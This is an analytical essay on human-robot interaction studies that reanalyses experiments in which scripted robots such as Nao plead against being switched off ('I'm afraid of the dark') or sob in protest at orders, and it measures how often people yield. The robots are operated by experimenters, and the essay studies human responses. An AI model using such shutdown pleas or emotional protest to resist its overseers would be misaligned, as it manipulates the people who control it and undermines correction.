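The four terms add up to about 1.13, and the one person who left the silent Nao on accounts for 1 of that. The interval runs from 17.8 / e^(1.96 × 1.07) to 17.8 × e^(1.96 × 1.07). If a second person had left the silent robot on, the odds ratio would have dropped from 17.8 to 8.7, while the risk difference would have dropped from 28 points to 25, so the risk difference is the better number to remember for this experiment.

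Only one of the 42 people whose Nao didn't plead left it on. This means that reluctance to make the effort of pressing the button, or fear of breaking the robot, can't be the main reason people left it on when it pleaded. Pressing the button did take effort, since 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed help from the experimenter.

Participants, however, had nothing to lose by leaving the robot on. The tasks were over, the data were being saved, and nobody had given a reason to turn Nao off. Horstmann and colleagues therefore measured the plea's emotional influence when giving in was about as easy as possible. Participants also knew there were cameras in the room and thought they were testing a robot's new algorithm. Some may have taken the outburst as part of the test and wondered how they were supposed to respond.

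People can see a shutdown as a death even when the robot doesn't speak or plead. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robotic arm made movements that suggested interest, and then asked them to switch it off. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and most of these students described the arm as having died. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself first, and most said it had gone to sleep. But seeing a shutdown as a death, especially afterwards, is different from refusing to carry it out, and almost nobody refused to switch off the silent Nao.

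### Did friendliness help?

Horstmann and colleagues expected the plea to work best when it came from the friendly Nao, which had already talked about its tastes and experiences. It worked slightly less well from that Nao, but the difference was too small to mean much.

Two news outlets nevertheless drew firm and opposite conclusions. Business Insider's *People in a new study struggled to turn off a robot* reports that people were much more likely to give in after a friendly interaction. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive are less likely* (2018) reports that being sociable was a disadvantage for the robot, which at least matches the direction of the raw figures. It says that about a quarter of the 21 people who heard the friendly robot plead left it on, compared with more than a third of the 22 who heard the businesslike one. Thirteen people left the robot on in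 total, so those fractions correspond to five and eight people.

The difference between these two groups is about 13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 15 points in favor of the friendly robot to 40 points in favor of the businesslike one. An experiment of this size can detect that a plea matters, but it has little chance of detecting whether the robot's friendliness makes the plea work better.

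### Fourteen seconds

Among the people who tried to switch Nao off, those who had heard the plea waited an average of 10.0 seconds before their first push, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who had not. Timing began only after the robot stopped talking, so the plea doesn't inflate Nao's figure. It does inflate the iCat's 34.5 seconds, so the two robots' figures are not comparable.

Most of the difference came from people who had met the businesslike Nao. The plea delayed them by about ten seconds (14.4 against 4.3), compared with about one second for those who had met the friendly Nao (6.2 against 5.1). Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the reverse, and they attribute the result to surprise. The businesslike Nao had shown no sign of feelings for ten minutes before it said it was scared, and people needed time to reconcile this with their impression of a machine. Those who had met the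 friendly Nao were already used to hearing it talk about itself, so the plea surprised them less.

The explanation is plausible, and the stress participants reported offers it some support. People liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked the robot more reported slightly more stress after the switching-off scene. So the people who waited longest did not seem to be the most upset. Horstmann and colleagues infer that the businesslike robot's plea left people more puzzled than emotionally conflicted. However, participants rated how likable Nao was only after deciding whether to switch it off, and having just switched off a robot that begged may well have affected their ratings.

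I would not lean on the 14.4 seconds too heavily in any case, because it's not clear that there is much to explain.

The average comes from only 14 people, and its standard deviation is larger than the average. Since nobody can wait less than zero seconds, a few very long waits must have raised it. For example, the published figures would fit a group in which two people waited 50 seconds each and the other 12 averaged about 8 seconds, close to the 6.2 seconds for the friendly robot. Allowing for the unequal spread in the two groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between their averages is about −1 to 17 seconds.

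If surprise explains the long waits, a businesslike Nao that suddenly told a joke should also make people pause, even without any distress.

The 10.0-second figure also covers only people who switched the robot off despite its plea. The timing data exclude 13 of the 43 people who heard the plea, but only one of the 42 who didn't.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with *survival analysis*. Here, that method would record a person who left Nao on as not having pressed the button by the time the experimenter returned, a couple of minutes later. The comparison would then include everyone, and a single result would cover both whether people switched Nao off and how long they took.

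### Attitudes to robots and technology

Horstmann and colleagues also looked for moderators, using one questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, with items such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot", and another on *technical affinity*, or enthusiasm for technology. They tested these only against how long people hesitated, so the results don't show who was more likely to leave Nao on.

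The plea delayed people less if they had more negative attitudes toward robots. In the researchers' statistical model, it added about nine seconds to the time people took to press the button if their attitudes were one standard deviation less negative than average, and about one second if their attitudes were one standard deviation more negative.

The pattern looks similar for technical affinity, with the plea adding about nine seconds for enthusiasts and two for people with little interest in technology. Horstmann and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis, but it missed their 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. If affinity made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 8 percent of the time. They found a significant effect of the plea among enthusiasts and no significant effect among the others, but this does not establish a significant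 difference between the two groups.

Both results come from the same 69 hesitation times, a few of which were very long. If two or three of the slowest people happened to like robots and gadgets, they could have produced both patterns. The researchers also suggest that the enthusiasts may have been waiting to see what the robot would do next, rather than hesitating out of sympathy.

### Why people left Nao on

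All 14 people who left the robot on explained their decision in writing, and some gave more than one reason:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Felt sorry for Nao because it was scared | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Had a free choice | 3 |
| Wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| Feared doing something wrong | 2 |
| Surprised by the objection | 1 |

A 21-year-old man wrote that fear is a strong emotion and that a good person doesn't want to make anyone, or anything, feel it. A 20-year-old woman wrote only, "Because Nao said he does not want to be switched off." More participants cited pity than the robot's stated wish, although Vincent calls the wish the most common reason.

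Horstmann and colleagues designed Nao's plea as a sign of autonomy, and they argue that people yielded because a robot with a will of its own seemed more like a person. But most of those who yielded wrote about its fear. In three short sentences, every participant in the plea groups heard Nao refuse, politely ask not to be switched off, and say it was afraid. Testing a robot that said only that it would prefer to stay on would show how much a stated wish influences people without an expression of fear.

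Written reasons are also explanations after the fact. Someone who froze because the outburst was confusing might later write about compassion because it seemed more natural or more flattering. The paper gives only the reasons for leaving Nao on, so it's unknown how many of the 30 people who switched it off despite its plea also felt sorry for it. Across all four groups, participants rated their scruples about switching Nao off at 39 on average on a scale from 1 to 101, but their answers were spread over much of the scale.

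The participants' inexperience may also have influenced their decisions. A few had met Nao before, but none had switched it off. Horstmann told Vincent that people react to robots socially without meaning to, in line with the media equation, but that this can change as they get used to robots. Her experiment recorded one decision per person, so it can't show whether a plea would still work after people had heard it many times.

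### Why everyone switched off the iCat

All 38 people in the Dutch iCat experiment switched off a robot that begged. All 62 people in the Kyoto experiment apparently did too, since the researchers had a switching-off time for each of them. In the Nao experiment, by contrast, 13 of 43 people left the robot on.

The stakes can't explain this, because they were higher for the iCat. Participants in that experiment had read that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality, while those in the Nao experiment were only turning off a robot that someone could turn on again.

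The obvious difference is that the iCat's participants had instructions to switch it off. If that explains the results, little authority was needed. In Kyoto, the signal was an alarm clock, the only instruction was on a sheet that the students had read before the game, and nobody else was in the room.

But the pleas were different too. The iCat expressed disbelief that anyone would switch it off. Nao said "please" and gave its fear as a reason, and most of the people who spared it mentioned that fear. The robots, countries and years also differed, so the two sets of experiments can't show whether the instruction or the wording mattered more. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, point out that Horstmann's team only gave people the option of switching Nao off. They and other researchers have since paired a robot's plea with an explicit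 instruction to switch it off.

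## Robots that object when people have been told to switch them off

Őrsi and colleagues, at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, told students to switch Nao off, an instruction like the one that everyone in the iCat experiments had followed. They then had Nao make a plea like its earlier one, saying that it was afraid. They report that a third of the students didn't switch it off, but that figure seems to include people who only said that they didn't know what to do, so it may not show that a plea can override an instruction.

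### Nao is afraid of the dark

The 106 participants were students with an average age of 21, and 72 percent were women. None had interacted with a humanoid robot before. Each student found Nao switched off on a table, filled in a questionnaire about robots and heard the rules of a short task, which included switching Nao off at the end. The student then switched Nao on. The experimenter stayed in the room behind a movable partition, supposedly because the robot must never be left alone, and secretly controlled it from a laptop.

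When the student was about to switch Nao off after the task, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." It spoke English, a foreign language for the students.

The experimenter started a stopwatch when Nao finished speaking. He stopped it when the student began to press the button, or said they didn't want to switch Nao off or didn't know what to do. The average time was 19.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 23.4. Őrsi and colleagues recorded that 71 students switched Nao off and 35 (33 percent) did not. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share is about 24 to 42 percent.

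### How many students refused?

The 35 seem to include both students who refused and students who were unsure, but Őrsi and colleagues don't report how many of each there were. They write that the experimenter told the unsure students that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it. They then write, "Either way, they turned the robot off", which most naturally means that Nao was off by the end of every session. Later, they write that the students who didn't switch Nao off asked the experimenter for further directions.

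*Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024), Őrsi's summary of his doctoral research, gives a different account, in which these students told the experimenter they were done and left the robot running. That would be real compliance with Nao's request. Some students may have done that while others asked for help, but the journal paper describes the procedure in more detail, and its rule for stopping the clock explicitly covers people who didn't know what to do. I would therefore treat 33 percent as the maximum share of students who could have refused to switch the robot off.

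Milgram counted teachers who hesitated but still went to 450 volts as fully obedient. By that standard, everyone in Debrecen may have obeyed.

The 35 are still worth considering, though, because saying "I don't know what to do" can be a polite way of refusing, and some of these students may have hoped the experimenter would let them off. The iCat's participants were alone with the robot, with nobody to ask, so they could only keep waiting or turn the dial. That may partly explain why the results look so different.

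### No silent Nao

All 106 students heard the plea, so the experiment can't show how many would have failed to switch off a silent robot. Horstmann and colleagues tested a silent Nao, and only one of 42 people left it on, even though they had a choice. It is therefore unlikely that many of the Debrecen students would have ignored the instruction without a plea.

It is weaker evidence of how many would have asked for help. If the student had reached for the button and Nao had said it was still saving its route, a sensible person might well have checked with the experimenter too.

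In interviews afterward, 51 students mentioned surprise, 27 uncertainty and 26 fear. Ten made remarks such as "But it's just a robot." Three coders sorted the comments into 14 categories, none of which is pity or sympathy, although the researchers suggest that pity may have made some students reluctant to switch the robot off. A few expressions of pity could have been lost because the experimenter wrote down the answers instead of recording them, but the published interviews offer little support for pity as an explanation.

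Őrsi nevertheless concludes in his summary that a significant proportion of people will obey an unexpected request from a humanoid robot "regardless of context". He points out that about a third of people did so in Horstmann's experiment too. But Horstmann's team counted people who left the robot on, whereas Őrsi's figure apparently includes people who asked what to do and then switched it off. Nobody left the robot on in the iCat experiments, which is also evidence that the proportion isn't always about a third.

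### Working with Nao as an equal or as its boss

Őrsi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people's working relationship with a robot affects how they respond to its plea. They expected students who had worked with Nao as equals to give in more often than students who had been in charge of it, because people tend to have more influence over those who depend on them.

The task used a board three tiles wide and seven long, with pictures of landscapes. In the equal version, Nao and the student each had to cross a board, and each knew only which steps the other was allowed to take. They took turns asking permission to move, and whoever was refused missed a turn. In the superior version, only Nao crossed, and it asked the student's permission for every step. In the third version, the student described a route through an imaginary landscape, and neither of them moved. Nao made a few comments,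 including "Wow, that's great!" near the end.

| Relationship | Switched Nao off | Did not | Average time to switch it off (seconds) | Average time for those who did not (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | 25 | 13 (34%) | about 15 | about 27 |
| Student in charge | 25 | 10 (29%) | 8.8 | 45.2 |
| Only talked | 21 | 12 (36%) | about 18 | about 24 |

Őrsi gives 8.8 and 45.2 seconds as the averages of the fastest and slowest groups without naming the groups. These times fit the regression in the journal paper if both groups were students in charge of Nao. The other four averages are estimates calculated from the same regression. The mean of all six, weighted by group size, is 19.6 seconds, as expected.

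The relationship made no detectable difference to the choice. The gap between equals and students in charge was about 6 percentage points in the expected direction, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 points in the opposite direction to 27 points in the expected one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The relationship may also have had little to do with the plea. Nao first mentioned its fear of the dark after the task was over, and Őrsi and colleagues suggest that responses to a request that arose from the shared work might depend more on who was in charge.

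The relationship did seem to affect how quickly students responded. Among students in charge, those who left Nao on took about 36 seconds longer to respond than those who switched it off. The gap was about 12 seconds among equals and 6 among those who had only talked with Nao. Őrsi and colleagues interpret a quick press as a firm refusal of Nao's request and a slow decision to leave it on as reluctant acceptance. They argue that students who had been giving the orders were the least willing to let a robot control them, so they found it easier to refuse than to give in.

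That may be right, but it relies on inferring what people were thinking from how long they took, which is risky for the reasons Krajbich and his colleagues gave. A student who stood there for 45 seconds and then said "I don't know what to do" would count as having slowly accepted the request, so the long times may measure indecision. Only ten students in charge were recorded as leaving Nao on, and their times varied widely (standard deviation 36.6 seconds). Allowing for that variation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 36-second gap runs from about 10 to 63 seconds. The gap within this group is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

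The three versions also involved different amounts of conversation. Students who were in charge only had to answer Nao's questions, while those in the third group talked to it the whole time, so the researchers can't attribute the difference in speed to authority alone.

The Debrecen students who switched the robot off took about 14 seconds on average, compared with 10 seconds for everyone in Horstmann's experiment who heard the plea and pressed the button. Some of that difference may come from having to understand a plea in a foreign language. Őrsi reports a much larger gap, 45.2 seconds against 14.4, and concludes that his situation distracted people more. He gets it by comparing the slowest group in each experiment, but his slowest group didn't switch the robot off, and Horstmann's team timed only people who tried to.

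### Do people who like robots give in more?

According to the paper's abstract, positive attitudes toward robots made students more likely to leave Nao on. Oberlender and Erel repeat this finding in their review of earlier work, but the evidence for it is weak.

Őrsi and colleagues predicted that students with more negative attitudes toward robots would be less likely to do as Nao asked. To measure these attitudes, they had students rate statements such as "I feel scared around robots" from −3 to +3 before the task. They found no significant difference in attitudes when they simply compared the students who switched Nao off with those who didn't. If attitudes had nothing to do with the decision, chance would produce a difference at least as large about 39 percent of the time.

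They then put many possible predictors into one statistical model, including age, gender, the working relationship, eight attitude scales and three scales from a questionnaire after the task. This model didn't predict the decision significantly either. After trying smaller versions, they settled on the one that fit best, which had three predictors:

| Predictor | Change in the odds of switching Nao off for each extra point |
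|---|---|
| Negative attitude to robots | multiplied by 1.67 |
| Comfort with Nao during the task | multiplied by 1.43 |
| Tension caused by Nao's plea | multiplied by 0.69 |

The attitude result is barely statistically significant in this model, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.04 to 2.7. That interval doesn't account for the search that produced the model, and a researcher who tries many combinations of predictors and keeps the best will often find some that look significant by luck. The final model included none of the scales for positive feelings, such as interest in robots or liking Nao. Students who had felt more comfortable with Nao were also more likely to switch it off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give in because they like robots.

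The tension result suggests that the plea worked by upsetting people, but the tension scale may partly measure the outcome it is supposed to predict. Two of the scale's four statements are "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off" and one about struggling to choose between Nao and the experimenter, and these two contributed most to the scale. If students who told the experimenter they were unsure were recorded as not switching Nao off, their uncertainty would count toward both the tension score and the outcome. The students also answered these questions after they had made their decision.

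Even if the tension came first, it could have influenced the decision in more than one way. Őrsi and colleagues suggest that the tense students may have been too shocked to do anything, or may have been obeying a robot that seemed frightened, and they acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between the two. Measuring tension before the decision, for example through skin conductance in the seconds after the plea, would at least show whether it came first.

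### Beliefs about mind and body

A person's response to a frightened robot might also depend on whether they think a machine could have a mind. Spatola (2019), in *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?*, tested this with a Nao robot that protested while a person asked participants to switch it off. He compared people who believed the mind is distinct from the body (a *dualist* view) with people who believed it results from processes that a machine could in principle carry out (a *computational* view).

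Őrsi and colleagues say that the dualists tended to have more negative attitudes to robots and were more likely to switch Nao off. They point out that Spatola published the relationships between these variables but not how many people switched the robot off, so his experiment can't show whether a third of people typically refuse to do it.

The direction of the result makes sense, because someone who thinks no machine could ever have a mind can easily dismiss a robot's claim to be afraid. But Spatola could not assign people's beliefs at random. Dualists may differ from other people in many ways, such as how religious they are and how they feel about new technology, and either of these could affect how readily they switch off a robot. Spatola also grouped various religious positions under the two philosophical views, and doing so may have hidden differences among those positions.

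Believing that a machine could have a mind is also different from believing that a particular robot has one. A committed computationalist can be quite sure that Nao is playing back a recorded line. Thellman et al. (2026) point out that people tend to deny that robots have minds when asked directly, but that the usual yes-or-no questions often don't make clear whether they are about today's robots or robots in principle. The questions also give people no way to say they are undecided. To find out whether belief in a robot's mind makes its plea more effective, experimenters would do better to ask about the particular robot in the experiment.

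### A robot arm that says nothing

In all of these experiments, Nao said it was afraid, so people knew what it was supposed to be feeling. The industrial arm in Oberlender and Erel's experiment had no voice or face. The two groups differed only in how the arm moved after the student pressed the off button. It either went limp at once or slowly folded up first.

Before that, the arm had greeted each student with a nod. During about two minutes of sorting, it leaned over the screws, turned from side to side as if looking at them, and nodded back and forth between the screws and the student. The researcher explained that the arm was collecting data to learn how to sort. A hidden operator triggered the movements. In a pilot, 15 people had watched the movements and agreed on what they meant.

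When asked to describe the experience, 17 of the 20 students who saw the sudden stop used negative words such as "lifeless" or "dying", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the arm fold. The difference is 70 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 48 to 92.

Some students also found the sudden stop upsetting. Of the 20 who saw it, 14 talked about their reaction, and 11 of those reacted negatively. One called it "tragic" and "kind of sad", and another thought the arm looked helpless. In the group that saw the slow fold, 14 students talked about their reaction, and only four reacted negatively. Eighteen of the 20 students who saw the sudden stop wanted the arm to move differently, and some suggested a movement much like the slow fold.

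Nobody designed the collapse to look like suffering, so even an ordinary shutdown can look like distress to the people watching.

But the students had just watched the arm nod and look around for two minutes, and Oberlender and Erel had no group in which it stayed still, so they can't say whether a motionless arm would also have seemed to die. Some of the students' language may also mean less than it seems to. People say that a phone or a car battery has died without feeling sorry for it, so the students' sad reactions are better evidence than their choice of words. The researchers report that all 40 students attributed human qualities to the movement, but the comments they quote include "I thought it broke down for a moment" and "It gently returned to its place", which could also describe an ordinary machine.

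Students also rated the arm as more alive, more intelligent and somewhat more likable if it had folded slowly than if it had "died". They gave their ratings after the shutdown, and one standard item in such questionnaires is a scale from "dead" to "alive", so some of them may have been describing the limp arm in front of them. If so, a low animacy score doesn't mean that they cared less about what had happened to it.

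The experiment measured how people described and judged a shutdown, so it does not show that the arm changed what anyone chose to do. The researcher asked every student to press the button "to prevent overheating", which made switching the arm off sound like a way of protecting it. The experiment did not offer students a choice or time how long they took. The arm collapsed or folded only after they had pressed the button, too late to influence their decision.

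Seeing the collapse could still affect a later decision. Oberlender and Erel suggest studying people who switch a robot off more than once, and a small change to their procedure would test whether the collapse influences that choice. After the first shutdown, the experimenter could restart the arm, let the student work with it again, and then let the student choose freely whether to switch it off. If students who had seen the arm collapse left it on more often than those who had seen it fold, the apparent death would have changed their behavior as well as their comments.

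## Robots that protest an order: the closet and the red tower

In the experiments described so far, robots begged when someone was about to shock them or switch them off. A robot can also object to something milder, such as losing its turn in a game or having to knock over a tower of cans.

### Robovie has to go into the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, introduced 90 children and teenagers (30 each aged 9, 12 and 15) to Robovie, a talking robot on wheels with a head and two arms. Hidden operators controlled the robot, which spent about 15 minutes being friendly. It shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, asked for help with a ball that was in its way and, after a game of I Spy, asked for a hug. Ninety-four percent of the children hugged it.

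During the next round, while Robovie was supposed to be guessing, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it anymore. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet," and asked her not to put it there.

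Another experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes. These are the percentages who agreed with four judgments:

| Judgment | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| Robovie was right that this was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |

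For comparison, 98 percent of the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all said it would be fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning. To pass, a child had to say that it was wrong to put Robovie away, that it would be wrong even in a country where people do it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or Robovie's well-being. Thirty-one percent passed when asked about Robovie, and 74 percent when asked about a person.

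The children's concern for Robovie had odd limits. Only 14 percent thought a person could not own it, and only 11 percent thought a person could not sell it.

Kahn's team measured the children's judgments rather than their behavior. An adult put Robovie in the closet, so the children had nothing to decide. At most four of the 90 children said anything while it happened, although a child may well keep quiet when two unfamiliar adults are in charge.

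The study also had no condition in which Robovie went into the closet without complaint, so nobody knows how many children would have objected on its behalf anyway. The 88 percent is probably the least reliable figure in the table, because the interviewer read Robovie's complaint aloud and asked whether the child agreed, which is easier than coming up with the complaint oneself.

### Nao builds a tower

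Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, at Tufts University, tested whether a robot's protest would make an adult give up on an order. They thought future robots might need to talk people out of doing something unethical, but warned that the same protests could also steer people toward harm. *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012) reported two experiments with students, and *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014) added a third.

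The students thought they were testing a robot that understood spoken commands. Their instructions were to have Nao knock down towers of aluminum cans, one red, one blue and one yellow. One tower was enough to complete the task, but the sheet said that the more cans fell, the better. It listed four commands, including "We're done", which ended the session.

The experimenter then left the student alone with Nao, supposedly to check a microphone. Nao put the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph and said it had built the tower itself, had taken a long time and was very proud. When the experimenter came back and carried Nao to the middle of the room, the robot said, "Please be careful around my tower." The experimenter left again and secretly operated the robot.

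In one group, Nao obeyed every order. In the other, it knocked down the blue and yellow towers without complaint but resisted when the student told it to knock down the red one:

1. After the first order, it said, "Look, I just built the red tower!"
2. After the second, it said, "But I worked really hard on it!"
3. After the third, it said, "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and sobbed.
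4. After the fourth, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down. It knelt and sobbed again just before or after knocking the tower over.

A student who gave up partway and sent Nao to another tower could return to the red one later, but Nao would protest at least once more before obeying.

All ten students whose Nao obeyed had it knock down the red tower, compared with six of the ten whose Nao protested. Both groups had watched the robot finish the tower and heard it say how proud it was, so that alone didn't stop students from having it knock the tower down.

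After Nao objected, eight of the ten students sent it to another tower. The other two had saved the red tower for last, so they had no other tower left. Some students tried to negotiate, although the sheet listed the only commands Nao was supposed to understand. One told it, "I want you to knock down the red tower and then rebuild it." In the second experiment, a student rebuilt the yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping that Nao would walk through both.

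Students who faced the protest also felt less comfortable giving the order, with an average rating of 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 8.5 in the other group. They thought Nao understood more (7.9 against 4.1). One wrote afterward, "This human is marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation than I had expected."

### How strong is the evidence from 20 students?

The protest appears to have kept the tower standing four times in ten, which would be a large effect. That difference in behavior could be due to chance, though the difference in comfort is very unlikely to be.

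Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of .0433 for it, which falls below the usual threshold of .05. (Their 2012 report misprints this as .4334.) A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the protest made no difference. Four of the 20 students spared the tower. If those four would have spared it in either group, the probability that chance would put all of them among the ten who heard a protest is the number of ways to pick four people from that group, divided by the number of ways to pick four from all 20:

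C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ .0433

This is a *one-sided* p-value because it counts only results in the direction that the researchers expected. A *two-sided* one also counts results that are equally extreme in the other direction. Here that means all four landing in the group without a protest, which is just as likely because the groups are the same size:

(210 + 210) / 4,845 ≈ .087

Briggs and Scheutz expected a protest to make people more hesitant, if it did anything. But a whining robot could also irritate people into finishing the job. In the later experiments, students who had Nao knock down the red tower found it more annoying than those who didn't. A two-sided test is therefore fairer, and its result is not statistically significant.

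Either way, the result is fragile. If one of the ten students with an obedient Nao had also spared the red tower, even the one-sided p-value would have been about .15.

The students also had no real incentive to make the robot knock down the red tower, as Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge. They doubt that many people would have spared the tower if offered a sizable sum of money to have it knocked down.

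### Five or six?

In the second experiment, 13 new students all faced the protest. The results section of the 2014 paper says that eight left the red tower standing, which would mean five had it knocked down, but the discussion section gives that number as six.

The ratings show that five is correct, and the six is probably a slip. Students rated how cooperative the robot was in whole numbers from 1 to 9. The average among those who spared the tower was 7.88, which is possible with eight ratings (adding up to 63) but not with seven. The other group's average of 5.4 is possible with five ratings but not with six.

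According to the 2012 report, one of the eight students who spared the red tower never ordered Nao to knock it down, and so never heard it protest. Of the 12 who did hear the protest, seven spared the tower.

### Another robot's tower

People might spare the tower for the sake of the robot that built it, or just to make the robot in front of them stop crying. Briggs and Scheutz tried to separate these motives in the third experiment, with 14 students. One Nao built the tower while a second one watched and celebrated. The experimenter took the builder, called Nao-7, out of the room, and the student gave orders to the observer. It protested in the same way, but on the builder's behalf, with lines such as "But Nao-7 worked really hard on it!" It also knelt and sobbed.

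Seven of 14 students spared the tower when another robot had built it, compared with eight of 13 in the second experiment, where the robot they were commanding had built it. If students cared mainly about the builder, the gap should have been wider. Briggs and Scheutz conclude that the protest itself matters more than which robot is wronged.

That may be so, but their data barely test it. The difference is about 12 percentage points in favor of the robot's own tower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −26 to 49 points. With groups this small, even a large effect of ownership could go undetected. The researchers also ran the two versions as separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned between them.

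### Did people yield because the robot seemed autonomous?

Students in the second experiment rated whether Nao was remotely controlled (1) or autonomous (9). The average rating was 6.1 among those who spared the tower and 3.0 among those who had it knocked down. In their 2012 report, Briggs and Scheutz sensibly suggest that students could ignore the sobbing as a trick if they thought a person was controlling the robot, but that if they thought it was acting on its own, the sobbing might mean something was wrong with it.

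The students who thought Nao was a puppet were right, since the experimenter was controlling it from outside the room. But they gave their ratings after the task, so their choice may have shaped their belief instead of the other way around. Someone who has just made a small robot cry might find it comforting to decide that a person was behind it.

The third experiment weakened the explanation further. Students who had seen two robots rated Nao as more autonomous than students who had seen one did (7.2 against 4.9), perhaps because it is harder to imagine one hidden person running both. Yet they didn't spare the tower more often, and students who spared it didn't rate Nao as significantly more autonomous than the others did. Answers to other questions about how much the robot resembled a person, as opposed to a computer or a surveillance camera, weren't linked to yielding in either experiment.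 By 2014, Briggs and Scheutz no longer considered the evidence strong.

### Four ways to believe a robot's distress

Rose, Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2008) argued in *Empirical Investigations into the Believability of Robot Affect* that "believable" covers several different reactions, and that a person can have one without the others. Someone who is certain that robots feel nothing might still flinch at a robot's cry for help. The engineer who programmed the cry might find it realistic and feel only relief that it works. Saying that people spare the tower if they find the robot's distress believable therefore leaves unclear which reaction is meant.

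Briggs and Scheutz adapted their scheme and distinguished four senses in which a person can believe a display:

1. The person *acts* as they would toward a more sophisticated being, whatever they think the robot is.
2. The person *feels* something like what a living being in the same situation would make them feel.
3. The person *recognizes* what the display is meant to be, such as crying.
4. The person *thinks* that the robot really has the mental state it is displaying.

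The first sense is close to the media equation, and Briggs and Scheutz argue that the data support it because most students turned to another tower when Nao protested. That isn't very strong evidence, since people also try another door when the first one sticks. The bargaining is more convincing because people don't try to compromise with a door.

They also think the data support the second sense, because students who faced the protest were less comfortable giving the order. Nao's distress probably contributed to this. One student wrote that it was uncomfortable "when the robot started crying", which also shows that the student recognized the display in the third sense. But some of the discomfort could have come from the awkwardness of repeating an order to a machine that wouldn't obey, or from worrying about having done the task wrong.

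It is unclear whether anyone believed the distress in the fourth sense. The questions about autonomy don't settle this, because a robot could act on its own and still not be sad. Asking participants whether Nao was actually upset would have been better.

The second and fourth senses were supposed to explain why some students yielded and others didn't, but neither did so reliably. Students who spared the tower were not significantly more uncomfortable than those who had it knocked down, although Briggs and Scheutz admit that their measure of comfort was crude. Some students may have felt regret too late to spare the tower. One who had it knocked down wrote that they probably wouldn't do it again, because it had made the robot cry. Another would have knocked down the red tower first to "see her mood while knocking down the others".

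### A robot on wheels

Nao looks like a small person, which might make its sobbing harder to ignore. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs, Gessell and colleagues compared Nao with the iRobot Create, a wheeled robot related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner. They modified the Create to be about Nao's size. As in the third tower experiment, a Nao built the tower, and a second robot watched and later protested on its behalf.

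Nine of the 13 students who gave orders to the Nao had the red tower knocked down, compared with 11 of the 14 who gave orders to the Create. Students didn't rate the Nao as significantly more like a person, either. More students turned away from the red tower at least temporarily when the Nao protested (8 of 13, compared with 5 of 14 for the Create), but chance could easily have produced that difference too.

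Briggs and colleagues take this as encouraging for robots that don't look human. However, Nao's protests saved the tower about 9 percentage points more often than the Create's, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 24 points in the Create's favor to 42 in Nao's. The experiment also couldn't show whether actions speak louder than looks, as the paper's title claims, because the researchers deliberately varied only the looks. The robots' actions differed unintentionally, since the Create couldn't kneel or hold its head in its hands and so displayed less distress.

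The Nao group repeated the third tower experiment almost exactly, but only 31 percent of the students spared the tower, compared with half the first time. A swing of that size is to be expected with so few people in each group, and it is larger than the difference between the two robots.

### A robot that types

People may be responding to the robot's voice. In *When Robots Object* (2015), Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz had Nao protest aloud to 21 students and in writing to another 21. The written messages appeared on a laptop after a beep, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs, and Nao still knelt and lowered its head.

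More students left the tower standing when the protest was written (11 of 21) than when it was spoken (8 of 21). The difference is about 14 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 points in favor of speech to 44 in favor of writing, so either version could be more effective. The researchers alternated the two versions by day instead of assigning each student at random.

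Briggs and colleagues nevertheless conclude that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant. Their own counts point the other way, and they may have misread the direction of the difference in a further statistical test. The experiment does show that people can yield at a high rate when a robot protests, even if it never makes a sobbing sound.

### Ten students without a protest

The follow-ups compared one kind of protest with another, and neither included a robot that simply obeyed. All the tower experiments together therefore have just one group without a protest:

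| Protest | Experiment | Spared the red tower |
|---|---|---|
| None | First | 0 of 10 |
| Nao, about its own tower | First | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Nao, about its own tower | Second | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Nao, about another robot's tower | Third | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Nao, about another robot's tower | 2014 follow-up | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| Create, about another robot's tower | 2014 follow-up | 3 of 14 (21%) |
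| Nao, spoken, about its own tower | 2015 follow-up | 8 of 21 (38%) |
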